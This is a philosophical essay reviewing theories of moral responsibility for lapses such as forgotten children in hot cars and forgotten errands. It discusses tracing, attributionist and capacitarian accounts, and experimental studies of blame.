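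Diamond thinks forgetting a child in this way is never a crime, because a crime requires a guilty mind and these parents don't know what they are doing. He compares them to sleepwalkers and people having epileptic seizures. But the legal code he quotes also allows guilt for negligence, and a person can be negligent without being aware of the risk. The comparison with sleepwalking is also weak, since the parents are awake, are pursuing a goal and would respond at once to a reminder.

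A court can acquit someone who is morally to blame, because a criminal conviction requires more than conduct for which resentment or guilt would be fitting. The Texas ruling is compatible with blame that falls short of "serious". The disagreement among courts and the public is more of a problem for Amaya and Doris's claim that it often appears reasonable to hold people responsible for performance mistakes. It appears reasonable to many people in Annie's case, but people agree much less about a parent whose child has died.

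### Looking for an earlier choice

Someone who thinks that all blame originates in a guilty mind could look for one earlier than the act itself. This strategy, called tracing, works well for drunk drivers. In *The Place of the Trace*, Murray imagines a man who leads the police on a high-speed chase with a blood alcohol level three times the legal limit. While driving, he has little self-control and little awareness of what he is doing. But he had both when he started drinking, so we can explain his responsibility for the chase by his responsibility for the decision to drink.

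A comparable decision is hard to find in the case of a forgotten child. Amaya, drawing on work by Manuel Vargas and Holly Smith, gives two reasons why tracing often fails. Sometimes no earlier decision explains why the person was unaware of what mattered, and sometimes one does but it wasn't culpable. Balfour was short of sleep partly because she had looked after a neighbour's baby until one in the morning and her own son woke her at three. Her decision to look after the baby helps explain her lapse, but it would be perverse to blame her for that decision.

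Murray adapts another case from the philosopher George Sher. A captain on a familiar route starts daydreaming and runs her boat onto submerged rocks. She seems responsible for the crash, but she never decided to daydream or to put herself in a position where she was likely to. Murray sees four ways to respond. We can deny that she is responsible, base her responsibility on an objectionable attitude, explain her control over the boat without tracing, or find a way to make tracing work.

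Defenders of tracing argue that critics expect the person to have foreseen too much. In one of Vargas's examples, a teenager named Jeff deliberately makes himself into a jerk and, as an adult manager, is cruel to the employees he lays off. Vargas objected that the teenager couldn't have foreseen this. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that he didn't need to foresee the layoffs, because he could foresee that he would treat some people badly if he became a jerk. Kevin Timpe also argues that tracing looks much less troublesome once we examine what a person needs to know to be responsible.

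This reply helps more with Jeff, whose earlier choice was bad in itself, than with forgetful parents. Parents could perhaps foresee that they would sometimes forget something important, because everyone does, but it is unclear what they should have chosen differently. Relying on habits is not a fault, even though it makes slips possible. A tracing theorist could point to a precaution the parent failed to take, such as keeping the child's bag on the front seat. That seems right for a parent who had already forgotten the child once and knowingly did nothing about it. Most parents have no such warning, and the quarter who report a lapse presumably include many who were surprised by it.

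Amaya also has a deeper objection. Suppose the parent did knowingly take a risk earlier. Then we can blame the parent for that recklessness, and the later forgetting seems to add nothing. Tracing would have replaced the parent's negligence with a different wrong instead of explaining why negligence is culpable.

Matt King turns a similar thought into a dilemma for tracing in general, which Murray sets out. If the earlier act was reckless, we can explain the person's responsibility without tracing. If it was merely negligent, we have to explain that negligence by something earlier still, and so on without end. Murray replies that King wrongly treats all negligence as alike, when there are at least two kinds and one of them requires tracing. If Murray is right, tracing keeps an important role. But Amaya and Doris can accept this, since they need only some culpable lapses that don't go back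 to a culpable choice.

A committed voluntarist can still say that nobody is to blame where we find no earlier choice. The failure of tracing doesn't refute this, but it does remove the easiest way for a voluntarist to agree with the many people who blame Annie.

### Fairness and a person's own standard

Amaya attributes to *No Excuses*, and to work by Randolph Clarke and Joseph Raz, the idea that whether it is fair to blame someone depends on whether she had a fair opportunity to behave well. If she did, it seems appropriate to hold her to account for failing, even if she did wrong inadvertently and never made a guilty choice.

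The idea is clearest when compared with cases where blame would be unfair. Zimmerman and Rosen argue that it is unreasonable to expect people to act contrary to what they believe. A cook who has never heard of food allergies could complain that we are judging her by a standard she had no way to apply. Annie can't make this complaint, because her own standard already counted against using the oil.

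The same is true of the parent in the car, who planned to stop at the day care and would have turned round immediately if someone had mentioned the child. But the parent could complain instead that knowledge is of little use when it doesn't come to mind, and that nobody can decide to remember something they aren't thinking of. The fairness argument therefore depends on the capacitarian view that someone with the capacity to remember can have a fair opportunity to do the right thing even when nothing prompts her to use that capacity.

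Judging people by their own standards also has an awkward implication. A parent who has never learned how fast a car heats up might escape blame, while a well-informed parent who forgets does not. Amaya can reply that ignorance is sometimes culpable too, for different reasons. He thinks tracing, despite its problems, is the usual way to explain blame for ignorance, and he doubts that one theory can cover every kind of negligence.

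Amaya mentions a second reason for holding negligent people responsible. He finds in Derk Pereboom and Vargas the idea that doing so may help people become more careful. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan object that the demand to be careful can't guide people who don't realise they are being careless. Amaya answers that it can still change their routines in advance. For example, a parent who dreads this mistake might start checking the back seat before locking the car.

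This reason is weaker than the one about fairness. It depends on whether blame changes routines, and the deaths recur every year even though the public knows about them. It is also a reason to have a practice of blaming people, not a reason to think that a particular parent deserves blame. If a cheap alarm in the child seat prevented more deaths than blame does, that would strengthen the case for alarms without settling whether the parent was blameworthy.

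### How much wrongdoing the argument covers

The argument needs only the weak claim that people "sometimes" violate moral norms through performance mistakes. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that blame always requires a moral defect, but it doesn't show that a large share of wrongdoing comes from such mistakes, or that theories based on bad values fail in most cases.

The psychological evidence doesn't establish how large the share is, but Diamond mentions several kinds of lapse that could do serious harm. Surgeons have left instruments inside patients, pharmacists have dispensed the wrong medication, and pilots have forgotten to begin their descent. A Florida detective left his gun in a cinema toilet because his son called out for him to hurry up. A child found the gun and took it to a parent.

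These may not all be blameworthy performance mistakes. Some may come from poor training or impossible workloads, which might excuse the person. Others may come from indifference. Amaya himself warns against overstating how widely people agree about negligence or how well they understand why they blame it.

Still, even a small share could matter a great deal to the people involved. A lapse may hurt its victims as badly as malice would, and anyone who has caused such harm will want to know whether guilt is the right response. They cannot learn this from a theory of responsibility that sets lapses aside as rare exceptions.

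### Doris on values and slips

The theory of responsibility that Doris developed in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015) is in tension with the chapter he wrote with Amaya. The book starts from evidence that people often don't know why they do what they do. *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* gives the example of elections, in which the candidate at the top of the ballot may gain several percentage points. Hardly anyone would defend a vote by saying that the candidate's name came first. Doris calls such causes defeaters, because a person whose behaviour comes from them doesn't seem to be exercising responsible agency.

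Many philosophers think that responsible agency requires accurate self-awareness, which would make it worryingly rare if people are often wrong about themselves. Doris drops this requirement. On his theory, people exercise responsible agency when their behaviour expresses their values, even if they are unaware of those values. He understands values roughly as strong, lasting desires for things people want for their own sake, which they use to make plans and justify what they do. Behaviour expresses a value when a goal related to that value guides it. Turning down a doughnut for the sake of your health expresses the value you place on health, but fainting in horror when someone offers you a cigarette doesn't, even though you avoid smoking it.

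This theory makes it difficult to hold the parent responsible for leaving the child in the car. Driving to the office may well express a value, such as commitment to the job. But none of the parent's goals led them to leave the child behind, and doing so went against what they valued most.

Murray (2018), in *Why value values?*, objects that Doris can't explain why people are responsible for mistakes and forgetting. In one of his cases, a cook forgets to turn off the stove and starts a house fire. The cook seems responsible, but doesn't value house fires. In the author's version of the commentary, *John Doris, Talking To Our Selves*, Murray adds that Doris can't dismiss slips as unimportant. How often people forget things is partly an empirical question, and if they do so often, responsibility may not typically accompany the expression of values. Murray thinks blame for slips is better explained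 by a capacity that the person could and should have used, such as vigilance.

In *Collaborating agents*, Doris (2018) replies to Murray by defending the role of values in his theory. He thinks values do explain many slips. Perhaps the cook doesn't place enough value on precautions such as checking the stove, in which case Doris can hold the cook responsible under his theory. Other slips may involve no relevant value, and Doris is not much inclined to hold people responsible for these, such as an ordinarily conscientious parent who leaves a young child in a hot car.

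Doris also questions Murray's assumption that people regularly hold one another responsible for slips. He guesses that the practice varies, and points out that prosecutors bring charges in only about half of the fatal hot-car cases. He says that "I just forgot" is sometimes an acceptable excuse, and that people probably reject it in these cases because the outcome is so horrific. If people do routinely blame one another for slips, he would be inclined to say that the practice goes too far and perhaps ought to change.

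So Murray is right that Doris's theory tends to clear people who slip, and Doris accepts this result for slips that involve no relevant value. This is striking because Doris co-wrote *No Excuses*, and he declines to hold people responsible in the case that the chapter uses as its main example. The two works don't strictly contradict each other. In its abstract, *No Excuses* claims only that holding people responsible often appears reasonable, and someone can accept this and still decide, on reflection, that the appearance is misleading. But anyone who decides this about slips in general can no longer use them to show that blame doesn't require a moral defect.

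Doris doesn't return to the platitude about moral defects either. His theory requires people's behaviour to express a value, but the value doesn't have to be bad. People can express a perfectly good value in doing wrong, as when someone pursues sexual pleasure by cheating on a partner.

Amaya and Doris concluded from performance mistakes that we should be pluralists about responsibility, which suggests a way to combine the two works. Values might explain why people are responsible for some wrongs, and an unused competence might explain it for others. Doris doesn't propose this in his reply to Murray. In answer to other critics, he does suggest that attitudes such as anger may sometimes be appropriate toward people who weren't exercising responsible agency, much as the law sometimes imposes liability without fault. He doesn't apply this suggestion to slips, but if it did apply, resentment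 toward a forgetful parent could be fitting even on his theory.

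## Whether a lapse shows what a person cares about

Amaya and Doris's argument depends on lapses that have no moral defect behind them. The parent who forgets a child in the car seems to be such a case. But most lapses are more like Randy's. He drives home without the groceries his wife asked for, and we naturally wonder how much he cared about her party. Attributionists, who base blame on the values a person's conduct expresses, think forgetting can express those values just as a deliberate act can.

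### Forgetting a friend's birthday

Angela Smith (2006), in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, calls her version of attributionism the rational relations view. On this view, a person is responsible for something, even if she didn't choose it, if it reflects her judgement in a way that makes it appropriate, in principle, to ask her to justify it. People rarely choose their beliefs, fears or desires, but these usually respond to what people take to be good reasons, so we can ask for those reasons. It would make no sense to ask someone to justify her height. On Smith's view, we can also be responsible for what we notice, what we neglect and what occurs to us, because these can reflect what we judge important.

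Smith's main example in an earlier paper was the time she forgot a friend's birthday, and both she and the friend felt that she owed an apology. She never decided to ignore the birthday, but if forgetting it reflected a judgement that the friend didn't matter much, the friend could reasonably ask her to answer for that judgement. Unlike Freud's account, Smith's doesn't require a hidden wish to forget, only too little concern.

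Attributionists therefore agree with Amaya and Doris that people can be blameworthy for something they never chose or noticed, but disagree about why. They accept the platitude that blame requires a moral defect, and they think the defect lies in what the person values.

Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, doubts that the forgotten birthday supports Smith's theory. Someone who steps on your foot in a crowded subway also says "sorry", and normally she means that she didn't do it on purpose. Smith's apology could likewise have been meant to reassure her friend. People who apologise for forgetting also tend to mention how busy they have been. Levy thinks they do this to stop others from concluding that they don't care. If Smith was that busy, her lapse may not have reflected what she valued, in which case her own theory gives no reason to hold her responsible for it.

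Levy also objects that a person can have a fault, such as indifference, without being at fault for a lapse that reveals it. Phineas Gage was a sober and hard-working man until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull, after which he became dissolute and antisocial. Levy finds it plausible that Gage became disagreeable, but not blameworthy. Similarly, a lapse might show that a man is a rather indifferent husband, but on Levy's view he isn't blameworthy for the lapse unless he had some control over it.

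Smith replies that when we criticise someone morally, we ask her to explain herself and to admit fault if she can't. This is more than grading her, which is all a school doctor does when she records that a child is short or has failed a hearing test. Smith thinks we can properly demand this of anyone whose attitude reflects her judgement, and that drawing a sharp line between bad people and blameworthy people would treat people as passive victims of their own characters. Levy had already argued that such demands are forward-looking. If I challenge your attitude, I make you aware of it, and from then on you may be responsible for keeping it, but it doesn't follow that you were responsible for it before.

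Smith's account fits the accountability sense of blame well, because that sense includes a demand to answer for a wrong. But the dispute between her and Levy matters only for people who cared too little. If Randy cared enough, his lapse doesn't reflect an objectionable judgement, and neither Smith's theory nor Levy's gives us a reason to blame him for it, unless he had earlier failed to do something he could reasonably have been expected to do.

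### Arpaly's unanswered email

Nomy Arpaly, in *Quality of Will and (Some) Unusual Behavior*, holds that a wrong action is blameworthy only if it manifests ill will or a shortage of good will, which she also calls moral indifference. In her example, Ophelia, a historian, emails Amina, another historian, to ask about an article. Amina can't recall the title, gives herself a day or two to remember it, and forgets to reply. When she apologises, Ophelia says that Amina would have remembered a message from someone famous. Gail, the department's administrator, defends Amina by saying that she forgets emails from famous people and emails about her own tenure case, and even forgets to ask for replacements for lost cheques.

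Arpaly points out that Ophelia and Gail disagree only about the facts. Both assume that Amina is blameworthy if she forgot because she didn't care, and not blameworthy, or much less so, if she forgot for some other reason. Gail's evidence is good because most people care about their own interests. If Amina is just as forgetful when her own money is at stake, her memory is a more likely explanation than her values. Arpaly calls this the self-interest heuristic. She warns that it can mislead, since some people don't care much about their own interests. Someone who insults his superiors as readily as he insults everyone else might be socially inept, or he might value authenticity more than promotion.

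Arpaly's view is therefore more modest than the claim that every lapse reveals bad values. She can accept that Amina made a performance mistake, and would add that this is why Amina isn't blameworthy. Attributionists can thus reply to Amaya and Doris that many supposed performance mistakes are really failures of concern, and that any genuine ones are excused. If both claims are right, no lapse shows that a person can be blameworthy without a moral defect.

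Even if a forgetful person cares too little, she may have forgotten for some other reason. Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, illustrates this with George Sher's case of Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she fetches her children from school. She gets talking to other parents, forgets the dog, and comes back to find it unconscious. Matthew Talbert, who holds a view like Arpaly's, thinks blame might be appropriate if she forgot because she cared too little about the dog, but can't see what would justify it otherwise.

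Montminy takes "because" here to require that Alessandra would have remembered the dog if she had cared about it as much as she should. He then changes the story so that she encounters a sick child and a fight between parents, and hears about a bomb threat. Anyone might have forgotten a dog in these circumstances. On a view like Talbert's, she is then not to blame for leaving it, even if she cares too little about it.

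Forgetting reveals most about what a person cares about when it is selective. Trakas, in *Mnemonic agency?*, describes a manager who is choosing whom to promote and forgets the mistakes of the default male candidate and the achievements of women and Black employees. The manager doesn't intend this, but a poor memory alone wouldn't produce such a pattern. Montminy discusses a similar case from Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in which a professor grades a student unfairly because he remembers the student wearing a baseball cap backwards. The professor's prejudice may be weaker than his wish to be fair, and he might correct the grade at once if he noticed the unfairness. So a person can unwittingly express a bad attitude even if he would act on his better ones whenever he stopped to think.

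This last point is awkward for Amaya and Doris because it weakens the evidence people usually give of their good values after a lapse. A quick and sincere correction shows that someone cares, but a worse attitude may still have contributed to the mistake.

### Two versions of Randy

Amaya uses Randy's case to separate two meanings of "careless". A person's conduct can be careless because of her motives, if she gives something too little weight compared with everything else. It can also be careless because it falls short of a standard of proper care, whatever her motives.

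If the party mattered little to Randy, he was careless in the first way, even if he held no grudge against anyone. If he cared enough but drove home out of habit, he was careless only in the second way. Amaya accepts the attributionist account of the uncaring Randy but objects that it doesn't fit the caring one.

Someone might reply that the caring Randy is impossible. Economists often treat a person's choices as revealing her preferences, and some philosophers of action accept a "law of desire" on which, roughly, people do what they most want at the time. If that were right, Randy's driving straight home would show that he wanted to be home more than he wanted to help his wife.

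But two motives can compete only if both are active. If Randy had reached the turning and wondered whether to stop, the stronger motive would probably have won, and his choice would have been some evidence of his priorities. The caring Randy never faced that question. The intention he formed on the phone was still as strong, but nothing brought it to mind while he was driving out of habit. Amaya therefore thinks it is a mistake to infer bad motives from such a lapse.

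An attributionist can answer that caring about something also keeps it in mind, as well as affecting our choices. Someone waiting for a biopsy result seldom forgets to phone the clinic. This seems right, but it shows only that caring makes remembering more likely. People can still forget something they care about a great deal, as the parents in the hot-car cases did.

Even if Randy would have remembered had he cared more, as an attributionist might say, it doesn't follow that he cared too little. A husband who cared as much as he should have could still have driven home out of habit. Worrying about the party all afternoon might have helped Randy remember, but it wouldn't have given him better values than a man who also thought about his job. Randy has a moral defect only if he cared less than he should have, and on Montminy's account that shortfall must also explain why he forgot.

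### How much a single lapse tells us

Randy's wife can't directly observe whether he cared, so she has to judge how likely it is that he didn't. Suppose that 10% of people care little about the errands they run for others and forget 20% of them, while the other 90% care enough and forget 5%. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, caring improves memory, as the attributionist claims, since the people who care little forget four times as often.

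In a group of 1,000 people with one errand each, 20 of the 100 who care little would forget, as would 45 of the 900 who care enough. Of the 65 who forget, 20, or about 31%, care little. Randy's lapse therefore roughly triples the probability that he cares little, from 10% to 31%, but he is still more likely to care enough.

Now suppose that each person has three errands, and that forgetting one doesn't make forgetting another more likely. We can then multiply the rates to find how many people forget all three. Among 10,000 people, 1,000 care little, and 8 of them forget all three (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Only about one of the 9,000 who care enough does. Someone who forgets all three therefore has about an 88% chance of caring little, so repeated lapses are much stronger evidence of caring little than a single lapse is.

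The pattern has to include the errands that Randy remembered. If he forgot three out of twenty, the probability that he cares little is only about 28%, lower than after one lapse on a single errand. People in a quarrel can easily overlook the errands he remembered, because nobody mentions them. The lapses also have to be independent. Three errands forgotten on the same terrible day may be little more evidence than one.

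The example also leaves out people like Amina. Suppose that another 10% of people care enough but are absent-minded, and forget 20% of everything, including their own affairs. The remaining 80% care enough and forget 5%. Three lapses out of three now raise the probability that a person cares little to only about 47%. Further lapses could not raise it above 50%, because absent-minded people forget errands for others just as often as people who care little.

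Gail's kind of evidence can separate these two groups. Suppose people who care little about others forget only 5% of their own errands. If Randy forgets all three errands for his wife and all three of his own, the probability that he cares little falls below 2%. So forgetting his wife's three errands can be strong evidence of indifference or almost none, depending on what else he forgets.

Even if Randy cares little, his lack of care may not have caused this particular lapse, since habit can cause lapses in uncaring people too. In the original example, 20 of the 100 uncaring people forgot. If they had all cared enough, about 5 of them would presumably have forgotten anyway. That leaves 15 of the 65 lapses, or about 23%, in which the lack of care made the difference, as Montminy's account requires.

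Someone who accepts this account should therefore be slow to blame anyone for a single lapse. The same reasoning is even stronger for parents in the hot-car cases, because very few parents are indifferent to whether their child lives. If one parent in a thousand were indifferent, and indifferent parents were again four times as likely to forget, only about 0.4% of the parents who forgot would be indifferent.

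None of this refutes Arpaly, because her theory is about what makes people blameworthy, not how to find out who is, and she stresses that it is often hard to tell. But if most people who forget do care, her theory implies that much everyday blame for forgetting is a mistake.

### Whether people blame someone who cared

Smith and Arpaly both draw on our ordinary practice of asking people to answer for what they forget. If people stopped blaming someone for forgetting once they learned that he cared, this would suggest that they hold something like Arpaly's theory. *Responsibility for Forgetting*, by Murray, Murray and colleagues, reports three online experiments that tested this. In each, participants read one of four versions of a story in which a man named Randy cared a lot or a little about a task and was under high or low stress when he forgot it.

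In the first experiment, 281 participants read about Randy, whose wife asked him to buy special ingredients for a friend's birthday cake. Depending on the version, he either wanted to get them or disliked the shop because it was crowded and the cashiers were mean to him. Just before he drove home, he learned either that he probably would get a promotion he needed to help pay his mortgage or that he probably wouldn't. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether it was his fault that he came home without the ingredients, whether his wife could fairly blame him, and whether he should feel guilty. Average ratings were above the midpoint for all three questions, and were somewhat higher when he cared little and when he was under less stress.

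The researchers saw several weaknesses in this design. The story didn't explain why Randy cared, so participants might have doubted that he did. They might also have thought he had brought the stress on himself by taking on a mortgage he couldn't afford. And a high rating could mean either that he deserved a lot of blame or that he clearly deserved some.

The second experiment, with 399 participants, addressed these problems. The story now gave Randy a reason to care, and the stressful news was a layoff. Participants rated his blame, fault, guilt and moral responsibility, as well as how much he cared. They rated his concern at about 5.8 out of 7 when the story described him as caring and at about 2 when it didn't, so they had taken in the information. Low care again increased blame slightly, while high stress reduced it more clearly.

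The third experiment, with 387 participants, used a new story in which Randy forgets to submit a travel form for a work conference. Depending on the version, he is either eager to go or not very interested, and his brother phones to say either that he can't come to a football game or that their father is in hospital with chest pains. This time, how much Randy cared had no statistically significant effect on ratings of fault or blame, but still had a small effect on ratings of guilt and moral responsibility. Whether the call was stressful had a large effect on all four ratings.

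Care accounted for between less than 1% and about 3% of the variation in answers across the three experiments, depending on the question. Stress accounted for at most 5% in the first experiment, but for up to 15% in the second and 36% in the third. On average, participants in the last two experiments thought Randy was at least somewhat responsible. Murray and colleagues conclude that people treat stress as a partial excuse and give little weight to how much someone cares.

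People still blame Randy when they know he cared. Amaya slightly overstates this when he cites these experiments as showing that adequate care doesn't affect how culpable people judge someone to be. Caring reduced blame a little in both versions of the grocery story. This also affects how well the results fit attributionism. Murray and colleagues take theories based on values to predict that people will hold someone less responsible if he doesn't care. Arpaly's theory predicts the opposite, since she thinks not caring is what makes a lapse blameworthy. The small effects they found were in the direction she would expect, but so much blame remained when Randy cared that the results still count against her theory.

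An attributionist could also object that the stories varied the wrong kind of care. Someone can be bored by cake ingredients and still care about his wife and about keeping his word. In the conference story, Randy's eagerness is mainly about his own career. Murray and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that Randy had no duty to care about, to avoid cases such as parenting, where not caring is itself a fault. But Smith and Arpaly are interested in concern for other people. A fairer test would describe one Randy who is devoted to his wife and another who is indifferent to her, and then have both forget the same errand.

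Murray and colleagues also consider the reply that participants may have used Randy's stress as a clue to his values, since stressful events usually involve things people care about, such as a job or a father's health. They answer that, if so, the direct descriptions of how much he cared should have mattered more than they did. This is reasonable, but the descriptions concerned a cake and a conference, and we may learn more about a person from news that his father is in hospital than from either.

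Amaya cites two other sets of experiments that support the same conclusion. In *Unintended, but still blameworthy* (2016), Laurent, Nuñez and Schweitzer found that people still blamed a negligent agent when they knew he had no desire to hurt anyone. The story of John, whose daughter drowns while he answers the phone, comes from Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* (2019). Their participants held negligent people culpable while accepting that those people didn't know or believe they were doing wrong.

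### Blame for being a forgetful person

Gail thought that Amina's general absent-mindedness was a reason not to blame her. In *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, Irving, Murray and colleagues tested whether people agree. Irving, who admits to being deeply forgetful, had noticed that people seemed to blame both him and his conscientious wife for mistakes, but for opposite reasons. They blamed him because his lapses were typical of him, and her because they thought she could have prevented hers.

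In the first of five experiments, 240 participants read that Randy had burned a cake he had promised to bake for a friend's birthday, because his mind was elsewhere. Versions of the story differed in whether he was generally forgetful or conscientious, and in whether he could easily have brought his mind back to the cake that day. Participants rated how much the friend should blame him, from 1 to 7. When he could easily have refocused, the average was 5.3 for the forgetful Randy and 4.9 for the conscientious one. When he couldn't, the averages were 3.8 and 3.6. His control over his thoughts that day clearly affected the ratings, but the difference between the forgetful and conscientious Randys was not statistically significant. A second experiment, in which 255 participants read about a man who missed his bus stop and kept a friend waiting, had the same result.

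People may take forgetfulness into account even when it doesn't change how much they blame someone overall. In the first two experiments, participants were told how much control the man had that day, so they had no need to guess it from his character. In the third and fourth, about 450 participants in total had to judge his control for themselves. Overall, forgetfulness still made no significant difference to blame. The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to separate two effects. In the cake story, participants thought that a forgetful Randy had less control, which lowered their blame by about 0.45 points. For a given level of control, however, they blamed him about 0.63 points more than the conscientious Randy, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

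In the fifth experiment, which examined the source of the extra blame, 149 participants read that Randy had burned the cake on a day when he had little control over his thoughts. They then learned that he was generally forgetful or generally conscientious, and could revise their judgements. Participants who learned that he was forgetful were more inclined to say that the lapse reflected the kind of person he was "deep down inside", which was associated with more blame. They also tended to think that he would have found it harder to stop his mind from wandering, which was associated with less blame, and the two effects again cancelled out.

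The mediation analysis is limited because the researchers measured participants' opinions about control and character but didn't vary them directly. People who already wanted to blame Randy may have decided for that reason that he could have concentrated. This is less of a concern for control, because the researchers varied it in the first two experiments and blame changed accordingly. Those experiments provide no similar support for the role of opinions about what Randy was like deep down.

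If Irving and colleagues are right, people accept that Gail's habitual absent-mindedness gives her less control, but they also hold it against her. This is hard to fit into Smith's or Arpaly's theory because, as the researchers note, forgetful people can still have genuine moral concern. An attributionist might suggest that participants took Randy's forgetfulness as a sign that he had never cared enough to do something about it, such as setting a timer. Participants were told that he got distracted even when doing something important, but not whether he had ever tried to change, so the experiments can't rule this out.

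Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people blame someone less if she tried to remember. This finding is open to a similar dispute, because trying to remember is a sign of caring but also a way of using one's abilities.

### Whether blame for lapses rests on a mistake

Talbert and Levy would give these reactions little weight, because they suspect that people wrongly infer a bad motive from the behaviour or the harm. Although Levy thinks blame requires control and Talbert thinks it requires only a bad quality of will, both can use this suspicion to explain people's blame of Annie or Randy without accepting that it is justified. The suspicion would also suggest that people implicitly share the traditional view that blame requires a guilty mind, but misjudge who has one.

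Amaya grants that people tend to think about mental states when they judge a morally charged action without knowing anything about the agent's psychology. But he points out that they might be thinking about what the agent should have had in mind, not what she did have in mind. If so, they need not be inferring a bad motive.

He also argues that the evidence goes against the suspicion. In a 1988 study by Karlovac and Darley, participants judged behaviour negligent and blamed the agent before they learned the outcome, so they couldn't have been reasoning backwards from the harm. He also cites Kneer and Machery's results and the experiments on Randy.

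The experiments on Randy are the most relevant, because they address the motive that people supposedly infer. When asked, participants in the second one didn't say that he was indifferent to the errand. Still, only about half of those who read that he cared gave him the highest rating for caring. A sceptic could ask whether those who did blamed him as much as the rest, and whether some people accepted that he wanted the ingredients but doubted his concern for his wife.

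Amaya's reply seems to show that mistakenly inferring bad motives doesn't explain all blame for lapses. But the mistake may still be common outside the laboratory, where nobody tells us how much a person cared. Amaya suggests that some judgements of the kind attributionists recommend may be mistakes of this kind. An outsider who hears that a child died in a hot car and concludes that the parent didn't love the child is making the mistake that Talbert and Levy describe.

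If people blame the caring Randy without thinking badly of his motives, they must hold something else against him. Many philosophers, including Smith, explain blame in such cases by looking for an objectionable lack of care. In *Vigilance and Control*, Murray and Vargas instead start from the limits on how much information people can keep track of. They think Randy is culpable because he was less vigilant than others could reasonably demand of someone with a mind like ours.

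## Whether the capacity to remember makes blame fair

Murray and Vargas are capacitarians because they appeal to vigilance. Capacitarians hold that an agent can be blameworthy for failing to notice or remember something if she should have done so and had the capacity and a fair opportunity to do so. Amaya and Doris's argument from fairness also depends on a view of this kind.

### Should have, could have and a fair chance

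The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart expressed the idea before it had a name. Greenberg's *What does it say about me* quotes an exchange Hart imagined over the pieces of a broken vase, in which one person pleads "I just didn't think" and the other replies "But you should have thought." Hart believed most people would ordinarily find the reply justified.

Capacitarians try to specify when the capacity to remember makes blame fair. In *Accounting for Failure*, Clarke describes Bob, whose eight-year-old son asks to walk the dog on his own. Bob is pleased that the boy is showing initiative. He asks where they will go, reminds his son to pick up after the dog, and lets them leave. The dog has been aggressive toward other dogs before, but Bob doesn't think of this. On the walk, the dog breaks free and badly bites a neighbour and her dog.

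Bob's failure passes the reminder test, since he knew about the dog's behaviour and someone could have stopped him by mentioning it. It also meets the capacitarian conditions. He should have thought of the earlier incidents, because they bore directly on whether a child could handle the dog. He had the capacity to think of them, because he has a normal ability to use what he knows when making decisions, even in a good mood. And he had a fair opportunity, because nothing blocked that ability. Stress, fatigue or drugs can mask or weaken a capacity that someone still has, and Clarke thinks they commonly provide at least a partial excuse. "I forgot" and "I didn't think of that" rule out malice, but Clarke doesn't count them as excuses.

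Philosophers have two main tests for whether a person had the capacity to remember. George Sher asks whether she would have become aware of the relevant fact in a range of similar circumstances. Fernando Rudy-Hiller has instead looked at whether she did become aware of such facts on similar occasions in the past. On both tests, someone can have the capacity to remember even when she forgets, much as a good swimmer can still swim while sitting on the beach.

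Clarke doesn't blame people for every failure of a capacity. He wouldn't morally blame an attentive and well-motivated person for dropping a vase. He calls this a pure performance error, a term easily confused with "performance mistake". She has the right intention and is acting on it, but her hands don't do what she intends. Bob went wrong in how he decided, and Annie in how she carried out her plan to keep peanuts out of the lunch. Clarke describes failures like theirs as a fault of will, even though nothing is wrong with what the person wants or values.

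Alisabeth Ayars defends the narrower view that people are blameworthy only for failing to use a rational capacity, such as the capacity to draw a conclusion from evidence. An engineer who has clear evidence that a bridge is unsafe and misjudges it could be to blame, but someone who forgets might not be, because memory isn't itself a form of reasoning. The worry is that forgetting is a mere glitch in a process the person doesn't control. Clarke answers that failing to act on a plan at the right moment is a failure of rationality, whatever part memory plays in it. He adds that the engineer's misjudgement could also be a glitch. This seems right, but it could be a reason to excuse the engineer too.

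### How much vigilance others can demand

Having a capacity doesn't settle how hard a person has to use it. In *Responsibility and Vigilance*, Murray defines vigilance as a disposition to become consciously aware of moral or prudential considerations that give a person sufficient reason to act or refrain. He distinguishes having this disposition from the level of it that a situation requires, which he measures by the effort a person puts into being aware of her surroundings and acting on what she notices. A driver needs little vigilance on a dry, straight, empty highway in Wyoming but a lot on a narrow city street at rush hour.

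On Murray's account, how vigilant a person is required to be depends on their other commitments. Nobody would accept a demand to pay attention for its own sake, but people who make promises have a reason to keep track of them. The required level also depends on how hard it is to be vigilant in the circumstances. We are more willing to excuse a foreigner than a local for making an improper turn at a red light. A man who forgets to buy milk because he is thinking about an academic paper has no excuse, but he would probably have one if he had learned that day that his father had died.

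Murray also wants to show that people control how vigilant they are. He draws on a model by the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen and colleagues, in which the brain weighs the expected benefit of controlling attention against the effort it takes. On this model, people can store an important task in a way that takes more effort but makes them more likely to recall it at the right time. They can also write a note or set a reminder on their phone.

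We all miss things we would have wanted to notice, and we aren't always to blame. *Vigilance and Control* discusses Faye, who is broke, has a family to support, and walks past a shop where she would have won a large cash prize as its millionth customer. She could easily have gone in, but she isn't to blame for walking past, because she had no way to find out about the prize. Randy differs because he already had the information he needed and failed to keep it available.

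Murray and Vargas also explain why people accept such demands. Most of us want to be reliable parents, friends or colleagues, and want others to treat us that way. Someone who accepts blame for a lapse signals that she still has the competence the role requires. If she instead says that nobody should have expected her to remember, she gives up her claim to that competence. Rudy-Hiller (2022), in *A Capacitarian Account of Culpability for Negligence*, adds that it would be strange to disown a lapse because one's memory malfunctioned. A person who did this consistently would also have to refuse praise for a witty remark that just popped into her head.

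These are good reasons for Annie to accept blame, but they don't show that she deserves it. A manager, for example, may have good reasons to accept blame she doesn't deserve for her team's mistake. Rudy-Hiller himself calls his argument pragmatic and says it is not knock-down. Murray likewise says that his account explains why we judge people culpable, but can't by itself establish that anyone is.

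### Blaming a goalkeeper

Rudy-Hiller compares moral lapses to lapses in sport. A goalkeeper lets in an easy ball of a kind he has caught many times. The weather is good, he is committed to the team, and he doesn't habitually lose concentration. Fans and teammates will still blame him, because he could have caught the ball and nothing prevented him. Rudy-Hiller thinks we blame people for moral lapses for the same reason.

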